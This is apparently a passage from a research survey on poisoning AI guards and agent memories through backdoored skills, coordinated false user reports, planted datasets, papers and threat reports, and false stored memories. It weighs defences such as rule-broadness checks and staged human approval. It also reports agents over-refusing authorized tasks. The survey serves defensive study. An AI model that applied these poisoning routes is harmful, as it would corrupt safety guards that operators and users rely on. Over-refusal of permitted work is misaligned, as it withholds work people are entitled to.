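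The researchers tested two learning systems on question answering, work with office documents and spreadsheet editing. They counted an attack as successful only when the agent took the extra action and completed the user's task correctly. The average success rate was 45.6% with one system and 51.1% with the other, compared with 0% when the agents learned from ordinary tasks. Writing the backdoor directly into the skill gave 51.7%, so direct access to the skill would have helped the attacker little.

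Those figures understate the backdoor's reliability. The agents completed only 50.0% and 52.2% of the relevant tasks correctly, so nearly every correctly completed task included the extra action.

In these tests, half of the 40 task records came from the attacker's poisoned requests. When only 5 were poisoned, the attack on the first system still succeeded 39.4% of the time. In a test with up to five further updates from harmless tasks, the backdoor remained, and the success rate stayed between 42.2% and 46.7%.

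Models built to apply safety policies gave inconsistent protection. Replacing the ordinary version of one open model with its safeguard version lowered the attack's success rate from 53.9% to 43.3%. The same change in a larger model raised the rate from 47.8% to 51.7%.

*SkillPoison* (Zhang, He et al., 2026) showed that an agent can learn a harmful skill entirely from tasks it completed correctly. The attacker selects tasks in which a particular method worked, then attaches notes that credit the method for the success. The learning system then writes a skill that recommends the method even for tasks where it gives the wrong answer.

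With 15 such tasks, the attack success rate ranged from 17.86% to 95.71% across two learning systems and three kinds of task. The rate was highest when the agent had to decide whether two sentences meant the same thing, and its accuracy on that task fell from 78.57% to 3.81%.

The attack depends on the attacker having more control than an ordinary user. In a test of logical inference, the agent's accuracy was 94% with no attack and 24% under the full attack. Without the attached notes, accuracy was 96%, so choosing misleading successes was not enough to lower it in that test.

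Zhang and colleagues also tried two earlier attacks that put the unwanted behavior more openly into the task records. In 36 attempts, the learning systems rejected the behavior 24 times, kept part of it nine times and learned all of it three times. That resembles SED's resistance to stored instructions. But in the main experiment, the same two attacks succeeded 84.41% and 93.55% of the time on the sentence-comparison task with one of the learning systems. A few failed attempts are therefore weak evidence that an attack will fail in other conditions.

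Skills are probably easier to corrupt because the learning system selects behavior to repeat. It may keep an unnecessary action because it appeared in several successful tasks. SED selects behavior to prevent, so the same method would have no obvious way to make it write a permission.

### Guards that learn permissions

LiSA is closer to the skill-learning systems in this respect because it turns complaints about wrongful refusals into permissive rules. At the letting agency, someone could falsely complain that the guard should have sent a door code to a contractor.

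Kim and colleagues recognize that trusting a permissive rule with little support can compromise safety. LiSA therefore counts the reports that support and contradict each broad rule, then cautiously estimates how often the rule will be right. It uses the rule only if the estimate passes a threshold, and the operator can set a higher threshold for permissions than for refusals.

For a rule with s supporting reports and none against, the estimate is

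δ^(1 / (1 + s))

where δ sets how cautious the estimate is. If δ is 0.05, one supporting report gives an estimate of 0.22 and ten give 0.76. This protects against a single mistaken report. But ten false reports that agree with one another raise the estimate as much as ten honest ones, so the calculation alone does not stop a persistent attacker.

LiSA also performed well in a test of noisy feedback, where 20% of the reports had the wrong label. Those errors did not all favor allowing the same kind of request, whereas an attacker would concentrate false reports on the one kind they wanted the guard to allow.

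An attacker may find it easier to exploit LiSA's local rules. When reports about similar cases disagree, LiSA writes narrower rules for that area, and these do not have to pass the confidence threshold. An attacker who disputed several correct refusals might create such a disagreement and get the guard to retrieve a permissive local rule. The guard would also receive counts of the reports supporting and contradicting that rule. It might retrieve a rule recommending refusal too, in which case its decision would depend on how it weighed the two rules.

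## What changes when a guard learns from documents?

To poison SED or LiSA, an attacker has to use the product or put text where its agent will read it. A guard that collects documents can learn from an attacker who has only published a dataset, a paper or a security report.

No published experiment appears to have tested the whole path from such a document to a guard's decision. Researchers have tested parts of it, mostly in systems that are not guards.

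### A guard that collects jailbreaks and papers

GuardrailAgent, Chang and colleagues' guard, keeps three libraries. In their tests, the first held about 2,400 jailbreak prompts from three public datasets, the second held summaries of 30 research papers, and the third held about 900 answers that models had given to jailbreaks.

The guard first compares a request with its library of known jailbreak prompts. If none is close enough, a language model checks whether the request fits an attack strategy from the summaries. A request that passes both checks goes to the main model, and a second agent compares the main model's answer with the library of bad answers. If the second agent catches an attack that the first two checks missed, the guard saves the prompt as a candidate for the library of jailbreak prompts.

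The software collects prompts from datasets on Hugging Face, a site where people share models and data. It favors datasets with many likes and downloads, and copies the fields that appear to contain prompts or answers. It also collects papers from a preprint server, and a language model summarizes each one that presents a major attack.

GuardrailAgent, running on an older model, ChatGLM3-6B, detected 93.9% of jailbreaks. Llama Guard 4, the best of the other guards tested, detected 72.0%. GuardrailAgent wrongly flagged 1.6% of 1,000 harmless requests, compared with 0.1% for Llama Guard 4. GuardrailAgent's library already held prompts made with GCG and PAIR, two of the attack methods in the detection test, so the test was not entirely new to it.

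Chang and colleagues fed the guard the collected material in 30 equal steps, and it matched the other guards after only one or two. That speed is useful for a company installing the guard, but it also means a new guard's decisions depend on a small amount of material.

### Rules from a company's own documents

A guard can also learn from documents that outsiders can't easily change. *Policy-as-Prompt* (Kholkar and Ahuja, 2025) describes a system that reads a company's product requirements, technical designs and code for an AI application. It looks for sentences about what the application may receive or produce. For a human resources assistant, for instance, it might find a rule that the assistant may use only resolved HR cases.

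One language model extracts and sorts the rules, and a second checks its work. The system adds examples from the documents and links each rule to its source. It then turns the rules into instructions for a guard. Security engineers can approve, reject or edit these instructions.

The second model checks whether the first has extracted and sorted a rule correctly. If someone had planted a false rule in a design document, it would pass this check as long as the first model handled it accurately. The engineers are therefore the main protection against planted rules, and it helps that they know what the application is for. Kholkar and Ahuja did not test the system on planted documents.

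It made many mistakes on honest documents. The best model found 53.3% of the rules that security engineers had identified for the HR assistant, and 19.4% of those for an assistant used by a security team. A reviewer can delete a bad rule but will find it harder to notice that one is missing. Engineers asked for changes to both sets of instructions but deployed them after minimal edits. With GPT-4o applying the instructions, the guards classified 68% to 73% of test inputs and outputs correctly.

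Internal documents also can't describe jailbreaks invented after they were written. Kholkar and Ahuja suggest that a later version could learn new rules from records of live use. That would help the guard keep up with new attacks, but it would also mean learning from users' text again.

### How a planted document could influence GuardrailAgent

Since nobody has published a test of planted sources on GuardrailAgent, the effects described here are inferences from its design.

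The attacker first has to get the document selected. Likes and downloads measure attention, and an attacker might inflate them or contribute to a collection that is already popular. The search for papers has no popularity requirement, but a paper has to be about jailbreaks and present a major attack. A malicious author could meet both conditions with a mostly honest paper. One summary added to a library of 30 would make up about 3% of the total.

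How the guard processes a document depends on its type. If the document is a dataset, the guard copies its prompts without rewriting them, and Chang and colleagues describe no step that checks whether each one is a jailbreak. An attacker could therefore publish a dataset that mixes real jailbreaks with ordinary requests on a subject they want the guard to block.

Something similar has already happened without an attacker. The guard wrongly flagged a request for a debugging exercise for interns, which resembled an entry in a public jailbreak collection that asks the model to act as a coding tutor. It also wrongly flagged a request for a one-day itinerary in Rome, which resembled another entry that asks for a travel plan. The passages that Chang and colleagues published from both entries look harmless. The researchers attribute the false alarms to cautious matching against old jailbreaks, but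 the guard could not have made these two matches without those entries in the collection.

Planted prompts are unlikely to make the guard more permissive. A new entry either leaves the three closest stored jailbreaks unchanged or replaces one with a closer match, so adding entries should never lower the similarity score.

The paper summaries are a more plausible way to make the guard permit what it should block, because one language model writes them and another reads them. A hidden instruction in a paper might change its summary. SED's rule-writing model ignored such instructions in Noor and Jiang's tests, but the model that wrote variants for Rapid Response often followed them, so the outcome probably depends on the model and the attack.

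A document could mislead a guard with a false claim, even without a hidden instruction. For example, a paper could claim that a certain kind of request looks dangerous but is a standard classroom exercise, and an accurate summary might repeat this. However, GuardrailAgent's summarizer looks for attack methods and their typical patterns, so it may omit a claim about what is safe.

Finally, the guard has to retrieve the planted entry when a targeted request arrives. Retrieval should be easy for a copied prompt, because the attacker can write the prompt to resemble the requests they want blocked.

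### Getting a planted rule retrieved

Experiments on this last step began with retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model looks up documents before it answers. *PoisonedRAG* (2024) studied an attacker who adds texts to the document collection to make the model give a chosen answer to a chosen question. The attacker could not read the collection or query the model. *Knowledge Base Poisoning Attacks and Defense for Policy-Aware LLM-RAG Framework* (Solanki, Praharaj and colleagues, 2026) reports that five planted texts per question were enough for a 90% success rate.

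Solanki and colleagues ran an experiment much closer to a guard's policy memory. Their system directs military drones and ground robots. Before giving orders, it retrieves the three of its 60 written rules that are closest in meaning to the commander's request. The rules cover matters such as when a vehicle counts as hostile.

The attacker in PoisonedRAG had to know the question in advance. Solanki and colleagues instead wrote rules full of words common to many kinds of command, so that each rule would be fairly close to all of them. A single planted rule was among the three rules retrieved for 17 of 20 commands. With five planted rules (7.7% of the total), an average of 2.65 of the three retrieved rules were planted.

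For one command, the planted rule matched only slightly better than the closest legitimate rule, with a score of 0.844 against 0.832. When a memory is small and its rules all concern the same subject, many will have similar scores, so a slight advantage can decide which ones the model sees.

These figures measure only retrieval. The researchers counted an attack as successful when a planted rule reached the model, whether or not it changed the model's orders. They also assumed that the attacker could write directly to the store and knew which embedding model the search used. Someone who publishes a paper and waits for a guard to summarize it has neither advantage, and the summary may drop the wording that made the text easy to retrieve.

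The guard Membrane retrieved planted entries much less often, even when the attacker wrote directly to its memory. Part of the difference may come from its retrieval critic, which rejected many of the planted entries. Solanki and colleagues also designed their rules to match every command, whereas a guard's entries usually describe one kind of request.

That breadth made the planted rules easier to detect. Each legitimate rule belonged to one of three categories, while the planted ones used the vocabulary of all three. A detector that looked for this pattern, combined with a standard outlier test, kept every planted rule from reaching the model. But the researchers built the detector around this attack, and an attacker who wanted to affect only one kind of command could write a narrower rule.

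### Documents that plant false memories

Many AI assistants keep notes about their users and past tasks. Attacks on these notes test whether a document can get text stored, retrieved and used, though they don't involve guards. Early attacks often assumed more access than a document's author would have. AgentPoison (2024) required direct access to the agent's memory. MINJA (2025) needed only ordinary queries, but the attacker had to interact with the agent over several turns.

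Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, removed both requirements. Their benchmark, MPBench, has 3,240 test cases in which an agent reads an attacker's text during a normal task, for instance in a file, email or web page. The researchers check whether the agent has stored what the attacker wanted, then start a new session with a related request to see whether the stored text affects the agent's behavior.

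The experiments used two agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, both running on gpt-oss-120b. OpenClaw stored the attacker's text in 34.25% of cases, and the text affected later behavior in 17.40% of those. For Hermes, the figures were 66.67% and 64.70%. Multiplying the two rates for each class of attack and averaging the results gives an overall success rate of about 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for Hermes.

Since the two agents used the same model, the gap must come from the software around it. Hermes saves information more readily and adds its memory to the prompt at the start of every session. OpenClaw searches its memory only when the agent decides to. Most guards search their memory for every request, so they are closer to Hermes in this respect, although they usually retrieve only a few entries.

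The attack most relevant to a guard that reads papers presents a false statement as ordinary information and contains no instructions. For example, a network guide might describe an unsafe login procedure as standard. Hermes stored 64.50% of these statements and OpenClaw 8.33%. Prompt-injection detectors caught fewer than half of the attacks that, like this one, had no obvious warning signs.

In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) tested more recent models with an attack they had optimized. One language model proposed ways to get a false memory stored, and another explained why attempts failed. This process produced a reusable text that the researchers could combine with different false memories and insert into different documents.

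They tested it on 700 pairs of documents and false memories. The documents included news articles, legal filings, patents and code. Some false memories were about the user's preferences or beliefs, while others were meant to change what an agent did, such as where it sent files. The table gives the results when the assistant itself decided what to store. The last column counts only agent tasks related to the false memory, with that memory already in the prompt.

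| Model | Stored false preferences and beliefs | Stored false memories about agent actions | Acted on the false memory in a related task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 97.0% | 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 91.5% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 6.5% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 67.0% | 89% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 81.0% | 82% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 96.2% | 88.5% | 80% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 was much better at refusing to store false memories about actions, but it still acted on most of them once they were in its prompt. A model that screens documents well may therefore give little protection if a bad entry gets in some other way.

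The researchers also tried a separate memory manager, which watches the conversation and decides what to store. This arrangement is closer to that of a guard, where one model often writes the rules and another applies them. The separate manager lowered the storage rate for every model, but DeepSeek V4-Pro's setup still stored 82.5% of the false memories about actions, and GPT-5.5's stored 46.5%.

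False memories mostly affected related requests. When another model chose which memories to retrieve, it selected the false one for 90% to 98% of related requests and 3% to 18% of unrelated ones. The whole attack, from document to changed behavior, succeeded in 41.0% to 73.9% of related conversations, 3.0% to 66.0% of related agent tasks, and at most 5% of unrelated conversations or tasks. If a guard's memory behaves the same way, a planted document would affect requests about one subject but not most other traffic.

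The attack also worked outside the researchers' own setup. They tried a selection of successful attacks by hand on the public ChatGPT and Claude websites, and 24 of 25 worked on each.

The comparison with guards is limited because the attack is disguised as a user preference, which a personal assistant is supposed to remember. GuardrailAgent reads papers to learn about attacks, so it has no obvious reason to store a user preference. A false description of an attack would fit its task much better, but neither study tested one.

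### False threat reports

Security companies already turn published reports into rules. *From Texts to Rules* (Cai, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) introduces SIGMERGE, a system that reads reports about cyberattacks and writes rules in Sigma, an open format for finding suspicious activity in computer logs. It extracts the attackers' commands from a report, adds information from public security databases and writes a rule to detect similar commands. Four of its rules have been accepted into the official Sigma collection.

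A bad rule in such a collection could spread widely. Virkud, Wang and Bates (2026) note that commercial security vendors often use crowdsourced rules, and that there is no systematic understanding of how people develop or vet these rules.

Cai and colleagues assume that the reports are trustworthy and that the attacker cannot tamper with them. They also note that the same command can be routine maintenance in one context and part of an attack in another. A false report could exploit this by describing a routine command as malicious, and the resulting rule would raise an alarm whenever an administrator used that command. This would resemble Chung and Mok's attack on Autograph, but the attacker would only have to write a convincing article. *GenTI* (2026) describes another rule writer that uses shared threat feeds and rejects rules that respond to recorded harmless traffic. This check should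 stop the false rule if the recorded traffic includes the command.

The available poisoning experiments test systems that sort reports or answer questions about them, not systems that write rules. Shafee, Bessani and Ferreira (2025), in *False Alarms, Real Damage*, attacked a classifier that picks out security news from Twitter posts. They had ChatGPT write posts that used the vocabulary of security warnings but had nothing to do with security. The classifier accepted 97% of them as security news.

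The researchers then retrained the classifier on these posts, labeled as real security news. Its F1 score was 0.93 after the first 500 and still 0.90 after 4,500, but it fell to 0.57 after all 9,402. By then, nearly half of the posts labeled as security news were fake. The researchers assumed human analysts would approve the fakes for training. Three analysts had reviewed them, but they knew the posts were fake and judged only whether they looked like security news. In practice, analysts could check the claims and would probably reject many of the fakes.

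In the most informative test for a rule-writing guard, one false document was enough to mislead a question-answering system. Jia, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *AuthRank*, built the system on about 300 excerpts from security reports, news and reference articles. They imagined an attacker who plans to use a new web domain for malware. The attacker first publishes a blog post declaring the domain harmless, under the name of an invented security company. When asked about the domain, the system called it benign and cited the fake investigation.

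This is an integrity attack, and it worked without any hidden instruction to the model. Unlike an incident, a document can contain a claim that something is trustworthy. The blog post even included advice to suppress alerts about the domain, which a rule writer could easily turn into an exception. Guards that learn from documents may therefore be easier to make permissive than guards that learn only from attacks, although one example on a question-answering system is weak evidence for this.

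The attacker in this example also wrote before any honest source had mentioned the domain, so the system had nothing to compare the false report with. When Jia and colleagues gave each document a credibility score based largely on how well it connected with the rest of the collection, the system answered that it did not know whether the domain was safe. But a genuine first warning about a new threat would also get a low score if its author was not yet in the collection.

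## Can a guard test a new rule before relying on it?

A guard can test a proposed rule without knowing whether the material behind it was trustworthy, because a rule that blocks ordinary work is bad whether the fault lies with an attacker, the judge or the model that wrote it. Noor and Jiang tried this on their poisoned version of SED, which had learned from one real attack to refuse legitimate requests to add people to Slack channels. They also tried the simpler repair of showing the rule-writing model a case that should be allowed.

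### Two repairs for SED

The simpler repair is based on Membrane's paired cells. The rule-writing model receives the record of an attack along with a similar but legitimate case, so it can compare the two. In the experiment, the researchers picked the legitimate case by hand.

The other repair, the broadness check, needs no handpicked case. It examines each rule before SED stores it:

1. A language model reads the proposed rule and the attack, then writes eight legitimate requests for the same kind of action. For the membership attack, these cover adding one person, adding several at once, inviting a colleague and inviting an outsider.
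2. Ordinary code checks whether the rule covers actions such as adding or inviting people without any condition about who made the request. A language model also judges whether the rule would block the eight requests. The rule counts as too broad if it fails either test.
3. If the rule is too broad, the rule-writing model adds an exception for authorized users while trying to keep the protection against the original attack. It gets at most two attempts.
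4. SED stores the new version if it passes both tests and still detects the attack. If neither attempt works, SED stores the narrowest version that still detects the attack, and the system logs the case.

In the last step, a rule can take effect even after the check has shown that it is too broad, because otherwise there would be no rule against a real attack.

The table gives the share of legitimate membership tasks that the agent completed.

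| Version of SED | Nemotron | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned, without a repair | 52% | 44% |
| Poisoned, with a matching legitimate case | 82% | 72% |
| Poisoned, with the broadness check | 88% | 60% |
| Clean memory | 100% | 100% |

Both repairs helped, but neither is clearly better. On Nemotron, the agent completed 41 of 50 tasks with the matching case and 44 with the broadness check, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On gpt-oss-120b, the matching case did better, but the percentages are again hard to reconcile with the number of attempts described.

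The difference on one task, adding several people at once, is larger than the Nemotron averages suggest. The agent completed that task in 8 of 10 runs with the broadness check and in 3 of 10 with the matching case. On the other four tasks combined, it did slightly better with the matching case, succeeding in 38 of 40 runs compared with 36 of 40 for the broadness check. A single example seems to protect legitimate requests that resemble it more than those that don't.

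The broadness check had an advantage here because some of its test requests were to add several people at once. The model that wrote the requests never saw the evaluation tasks, but the four types of request fit those tasks well. The researchers may have specified these types in advance, and a company facing an unfamiliar attack might not know which types to specify.

The original injection failed in all 60 attempts with either repair, so the narrower rules still stopped the attack they came from. Noor and Jiang do not report testing variants of that attack. With an exception for authorized users, one obvious variant attackers could try is hidden text that falsely claims an authorized user made the request.

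### What a small test can miss

Eight requests are few. Suppose a rule wrongly blocks 10% of the legitimate requests of a certain kind. The chance that it blocks none of eight independent test requests is

0.9^8 ≈ 0.43

With 30 test requests, the chance falls to about 4%. Generating more requests is easy, but the calculation assumes they resemble users' actual requests. A language model may write typical requests and leave out the unusual ones that a rule is most likely to block.

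Another option is to replay records of real work. *MetaAct* (2026) does this for agents that act in simulated environments, where the learned constraints prevent failed actions and have nothing to do with attacks. It accepts a constraint g only if

cov(g) ≥ τ_cov, eff(g) ≤ τ_eff and ok(g) ≤ τ_safe

Here cov(g) measures how many recorded failures the constraint g covers, eff(g) is the share of useful recorded actions it would block, and ok(g) is the same share computed only over successful runs. The τ values are fixed limits. An action counts as useful only if it changed what the agent could observe, so a constraint isn't penalized for blocking actions that did nothing.

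Real records include unusual requests that a model might not invent, but SED would have to start keeping records of harmless episodes before it could use them this way. Records also cover only the past. Chung and Mok exploited this weakness when they got a worm filter to block web pages that did not exist yet. Generated requests can cover some future work, so a guard would benefit from using both.

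The test set should also include legitimate work done during an attack. The rules GPT-5.5 wrote for HARD failed on this kind of work, even though Ruan and colleagues designed the system to make the smallest change that fixes each failure.

Monitoring rules after they take effect is a poor substitute for testing them first. *MetaAct* retires a constraint if it has performed badly over at least four uses, but only 2 of its 23 constraints in one environment were used that often, so this monitoring did not affect the reported results. A guard's rule against a rare attack could similarly be in effect for months before anyone had enough evidence to judge it.

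### Why an agent over-applies a correct rule

Narrowing the rules did not solve the whole problem. In the Nemotron runs, the broadness check narrowed nine of the ten broad rules, but the agent still failed six legitimate tasks across five of the ten runs. The remaining broad rule was in only one run, and no run had more than two failures, so at least four of the six failures happened in runs where every rule had passed the check.

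Noor and Jiang also found that some rules contained the right exception, but the agent still refused a legitimate request that looked much like the attack.

Agents often refuse authorized tasks that look risky, even without any learned rules. *AgentBoundary* (Yang, Mi and colleagues, 2026) tested several versions of the same task, separately varying how risky it looked and whether the agent had permission to do it. GPT-5.5 blocked 99.5% of unauthorized actions that looked routine, but completed only 28.7% of authorized tasks that looked risky. Kimi K3 blocked just as many unauthorized actions and completed 58.7% of the authorized tasks that looked risky, so strong security does not require refusing as many of them as GPT-5.5 did.

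Most of these failures probably come from caution. An uncensored version of the open model Qwen3.8-27B completed 90.2% of the authorized tasks that looked risky, compared with 37.1% for the ordinary version. But it also blocked only 66.4% of the unauthorized actions, compared with 97.4%. An agent that receives a new security rule may therefore already be inclined to refuse, and the exception has to overcome that inclination.

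Yang and colleagues reduced the problem by training a small module that revises the agent's reasoning just before its next action, using what the agent has found out during the task. Across ten setups, completion of the risky-looking authorized tasks rose by an average of 18.2 percentage points, and blocking of the routine-looking unauthorized actions rose by 5.4 points. The improvement in both suggests that the agents often had the information they needed but did not use it well.

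The position of an exception can matter too. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, tested language models that decide whether an agent has broken a written policy. They moved the exceptions from the body of the policy to a separate section at the front, and three annotators confirmed the meaning was unchanged. In three of the four smaller models, moving the exceptions changed 6.4% to 9.1% more verdicts than running the same prompt again. A larger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed no such increase.

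When Weng and colleagues replaced a strict policy with a lenient one, the smaller models changed 32% to 71% of their verdicts, almost all from unsafe to safe. The models therefore followed the policy's content, but they also reacted to its layout. In SED, an exception might therefore work when the broadness check reads the rule alone, then fail after the organizer merges that rule with others.

The broadness check is also limited because different models test and apply the rule. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash judged whether each rule would block the eight requests, but Nemotron or gpt-oss-120b had to follow it. Noor and Jiang suggest that the check may have helped gpt-oss-120b less because that model was worse at applying the distinction between trusted and untrusted requests, but they did not test this.

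A better test would give the requests to the actual agent, with all its rules in place, and check whether it completes them. Noor and Jiang recommend that future defenses check how a rule changes an agent's behavior before storing it permanently. Such a test would need at least eight agent runs per rule and a safe copy of the tools, so that the tests don't add real people to real channels.

### Waiting for enough reports

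LiSA, the guard that learns from user reports, keeps each broad rule inactive until it has enough evidence for the rule. In experiments that Kim and colleagues published in May 2026, the guard received reports of its mistakes at the end of each simulated day, and a language model turned them into at most three general rules.

LiSA treats the accuracy of a rule, meaning the chance that it will be right the next time it comes up, as an unknown number between 0 and 1. At first, every value is equally likely. After s supporting reports and c contradicting ones, the likely values follow the distribution

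Beta(1 + s, 1 + c)

This distribution narrows as reports accumulate. LiSA takes the distribution's 5% quantile, the value that the true accuracy has only a 5% chance of falling below. By default, it uses the rule only if that value is at least 0.55.

If s reports support the rule and none contradict it, the chance that its accuracy is below x is x^(s+1). The 5% quantile is therefore 0.05^(1/(s+1)), which is 0.549 for four supporting reports, just short of the threshold, and 0.607 for five. A threshold of 0.8 requires 13 supporting reports.

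The simple share of supporting reports would be less cautious than the quantile, because a rule whose only report supported it would score a perfect 1. Kim and colleagues compared the two methods when 20% of the reports had the wrong label, using macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for requests that should be allowed and requests that should be refused. LiSA scored 0.854 with no threshold, 0.883 with the simple share, and 0.917 with the quantile.

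LiSA scored 0.962 with accurate reports and 0.917 when 20% of the labels were wrong. That is a good result, since the same guard scored 0.818 without learning anything. ReasoningBank, which also writes general rules but has no such threshold, fell from 0.936 to 0.857.

But these errors were quite unlike an attack. The researchers flipped each label independently, and the guard received reports only about its real mistakes. With only two possible labels, flipping the correct label on a mistake restores the guard's wrong decision. The false reports in this test could therefore reinforce existing mistakes, but the guard never received a report that a correct decision was wrong. An attacker who wanted a door code would send that kind of report after the guard correctly refused to reveal it.

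### How many false reports an attacker would need

The formula implies how many coordinated false reports it would take to activate a broad rule, although Kim and colleagues did not test any. The table shows the smallest number of supporting reports needed, calculated from the formula. The 0.55 column agrees with the examples in the paper.

| Contradicting reports | Supporting reports needed at 0.55 | Supporting reports needed at 0.8 |
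|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 13 |
| 1 | 7 | 20 |
| 2 | 9 | 27 |
| 3 | 11 | 33 |
| 5 | 15 | 44 |

At the default threshold, one person with five accounts could therefore activate a rule that nobody contradicts.

Each time an honest user contradicts a bad rule, the attacker needs two more reports at a threshold of 0.55 and about six more at 0.8. A higher threshold therefore gives honest users more power to stop the rule. But they have to notice the problem first, and someone who benefits from a wrongful permission is unlikely to report it. Contradictions should work better against a rule that refuses legitimate requests, because the people it blocks have a reason to complain.

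Because of how LiSA counts reports, an attack can need fewer false reports than the table suggests. LiSA credits a new rule with every report from that day that has the same label, whatever the report was about. Suppose six honest tenants complain about wrongful refusals on various subjects, one person reports a missed attack, and an attacker falsely complains that the guard should have sent a contractor a door code. If the model writes a rule allowing door codes for contractors, the rule starts with seven supporting reports and one contradicting report. It can take effect immediately, even though only the attacker's report concerned door codes.

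LiSA can also count the same report more than once. It may write three similar rules from one day's reports, give each the full count, and then add the counts when it merges the rules. Two false reports could then count as six. One permissive privacy rule in the paper has 170 supporting reports, yet the guard handled only 500 requests in each privacy simulation and received reports only on its mistakes. Repeated counting probably explains part of that total.

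The guard would fix both problems if it counted only reports about the rule's own subject and counted each one once, but rules learned from honest reports would then take longer to reach the threshold.

Producing a permissive local rule could take even fewer false reports, because LiSA doesn't apply the threshold to local rules. It can write them when a group of similar cases has just one case with each label, so a single false report could produce a permissive local rule if it closely resembled an honest report with the opposite label. LiSA would also write the opposing rule, so the guard's decision might not change.

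An operator who turns off local rules loses much of LiSA's benefit. When reports were accurate, removing local rules lowered the score from 0.962 to 0.931, while removing the confidence threshold lowered it only to 0.959. Requiring several reports from different people on each side of a disagreement might keep most of the benefit, but nobody appears to have tested this.

### Separating the people and programs that propose from those that approve

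LiSA counts opinions about a rule but does not test the rule on separate cases before using it. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, October 2026) describes a guard at Uber that does test new rules this way. The guard protects customer-facing agents, and written lists specify which requests and answers to allow or block for each agent. Uber revises the lists when the product changes, new attacks appear or the guard makes mistakes.

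A revision goes through several stages:

1. Uber divides its examples into a discovery pool, which suggests changes, and held-out pools, which test them. Near-duplicates, related conversations and variants from the same attack campaign all stay in one pool.
2. A program called the proposer groups the guard's errors from the discovery pool and drafts a change. It cannot alter the examples' labels, approve its own draft or edit the live rules.
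3. The draft must meet fixed standards on three test sets: clear-cut cases, attacks and difficult boundary cases, and samples of real traffic.
4. A human reviewer decides whether the draft may go further.
5. The draft then runs in shadow mode, which means that it judges a sample of live requests without affecting them. Uber compares its decisions with those of the current rules.
6. Uber applies the draft to a limited amount of traffic before adopting it fully, and can restore the previous version if something goes wrong.

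Keeping related examples together makes the test harder to poison. Suppose an attacker sends ten nearly identical messages and the company splits them at random between a discovery pool and a test pool of equal size. All ten would land in the same pool about 0.2% of the time. In almost every other case, the attacker's messages would both suggest a rule and help confirm it.

Uber also limits how many examples it samples from each source, so one prolific user cannot dominate the test. To label real traffic, it uses a stronger language model that does not see the guard's decision. People then review the cases where the model and the guard disagree, along with a sample of those where they agree, to catch mistakes that both make.

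Because of the limits on the proposer, a successful prompt injection would produce only a bad draft, which would still have to pass the tests and a human review. In the SED experiments, by contrast, one model judged the episode, wrote the rule and ran the broadness check, so a weakness in that model could affect all three steps.

Pal and colleagues tested whether revising the guard's allowed list improved its decisions on examples that had not led to those revisions. They divided their benchmark into three parts and tested each version of the list on a different part. Accuracy rose from 91.9% to 96.1%, then to 96.7%. The share of requests and answers that the guard wrongly allowed fell from 11.5% to 5.1%, then to 2.7%. Wrongful refusals fell from 4.8% to 2.7%, then rose to 3.9%. This rise amounts to about four extra refusals, so it may be due to chance.

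Another experiment in the paper shows how a test that measures only how many attacks a guard catches can mislead. When the researchers added a list of prohibited requests to the revised list of allowed ones, the share of attacks the guard caught rose from 97.0% to 99.2%. But the share of legitimate requests and answers it wrongly refused rose from 3.6% to 8.2%, and its overall accuracy fell.

None of this measures resistance to poisoning. Pal and colleagues exclude memory poisoning from the attacks they consider, and their benchmark results are for revisions made from unpoisoned examples. The case for the approval process is based on its design rather than tests, much like the case for Sangfor's human confirmation.

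A shadow test could still miss a very narrow rule. If one request in 10,000 mentions a certain company, a test on 10,000 random requests has about a 37% chance of including none that mention it. But if even one appears, the old and new rules will produce different decisions on it, which should attract more attention than a tiny change in the overall refusal rate.

### How much delay is worth accepting

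Testing takes time, and attackers can keep using a successful attack until the new rule takes effect. Human confirmation need not be the main delay. Ming and colleagues report that a typical update to Sangfor's production guard takes 16 hours. Staff spend two of those hours confirming the threat and preparing examples, so dropping that step would save about an eighth of the time. Generating the training data takes about five hours, checking and selecting it takes three, and training takes six.

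That comparison is less favorable for guards that store written rules. SED needs no training run, so a two-hour human review would account for most of its delay. Automated tests are faster. The broadness check uses a few language-model calls, and even running the real agent on several dozen requests would be quick compared with retraining a model.

An operator also has to decide what performance a new version must preserve. Sangfor applies its 5-point limit on lost F1 only against the version being replaced, so small losses could add up over many updates. This did not happen in the six rounds that Ming and colleagues report. The guard scored 96.65 on the first new threat right after learning it and 96.24 five updates later. Also comparing each version with a fixed reference would catch a slow decline, including one an attacker caused gradually.

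How long a guard should wait before adopting a rule also depends on what the rule does. Delaying a prohibition may let a known attack keep working. Delaying a permission mostly prolongs refusals that users already face, while a wrong permission can lead the guard to release a door code that nobody can take back. It therefore makes sense to adopt a narrow prohibition as soon as it passes automated tests on legitimate work and have a person review it later, but to adopt a new permission only after that review.

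LiSA's separate thresholds for permissions and refusals are a step in this direction, but their value is still uncertain. Kim and colleagues found that rules in their simulations often reached high confidence within 5 to 10 days, so changing the two thresholds revealed little about the balance between wrongful permissions and wrongful refusals.

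## Does giving untrusted sources less weight protect the rules?

Tests check a rule's effects, and thresholds set how many reports it needs. A guard could also consider where the material came from, and give less weight to a stranger's email or an unknown website than to the company's own staff.

Most experiments on giving untrusted sources less weight use the memories of ordinary AI assistants. These experiments are relevant to guards because a guard searches its policy memory much as an assistant searches its own memory.

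### Why reading the text is not enough

A simpler defense is to check each text before storing it and reject anything suspicious. *Utility Under Attack* (Karunanidhi, 2026) tested such a screen in Aegis, an open-source memory system that Karunanidhi's own company develops.

The experiment used LongMemEval, a benchmark of questions about long chat histories. For each of 120 questions, a language model wrote three short exchanges that stated a wrong answer in conversational language. For instance, if the user had 20 music playlists, the planted exchanges gave the number as 15. The exchanges contained no instructions, and nobody refined them by testing them on the system. The 360 planted exchanges made up about 1.2% of the memory.

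The assistant answered 85.0% of the questions correctly before the attack and 30.0% after it. Aegis retrieves 15 memories per question, and 20% of those it retrieved were planted, so the search must have returned all three planted exchanges almost every time. One of them ranked first for every question.

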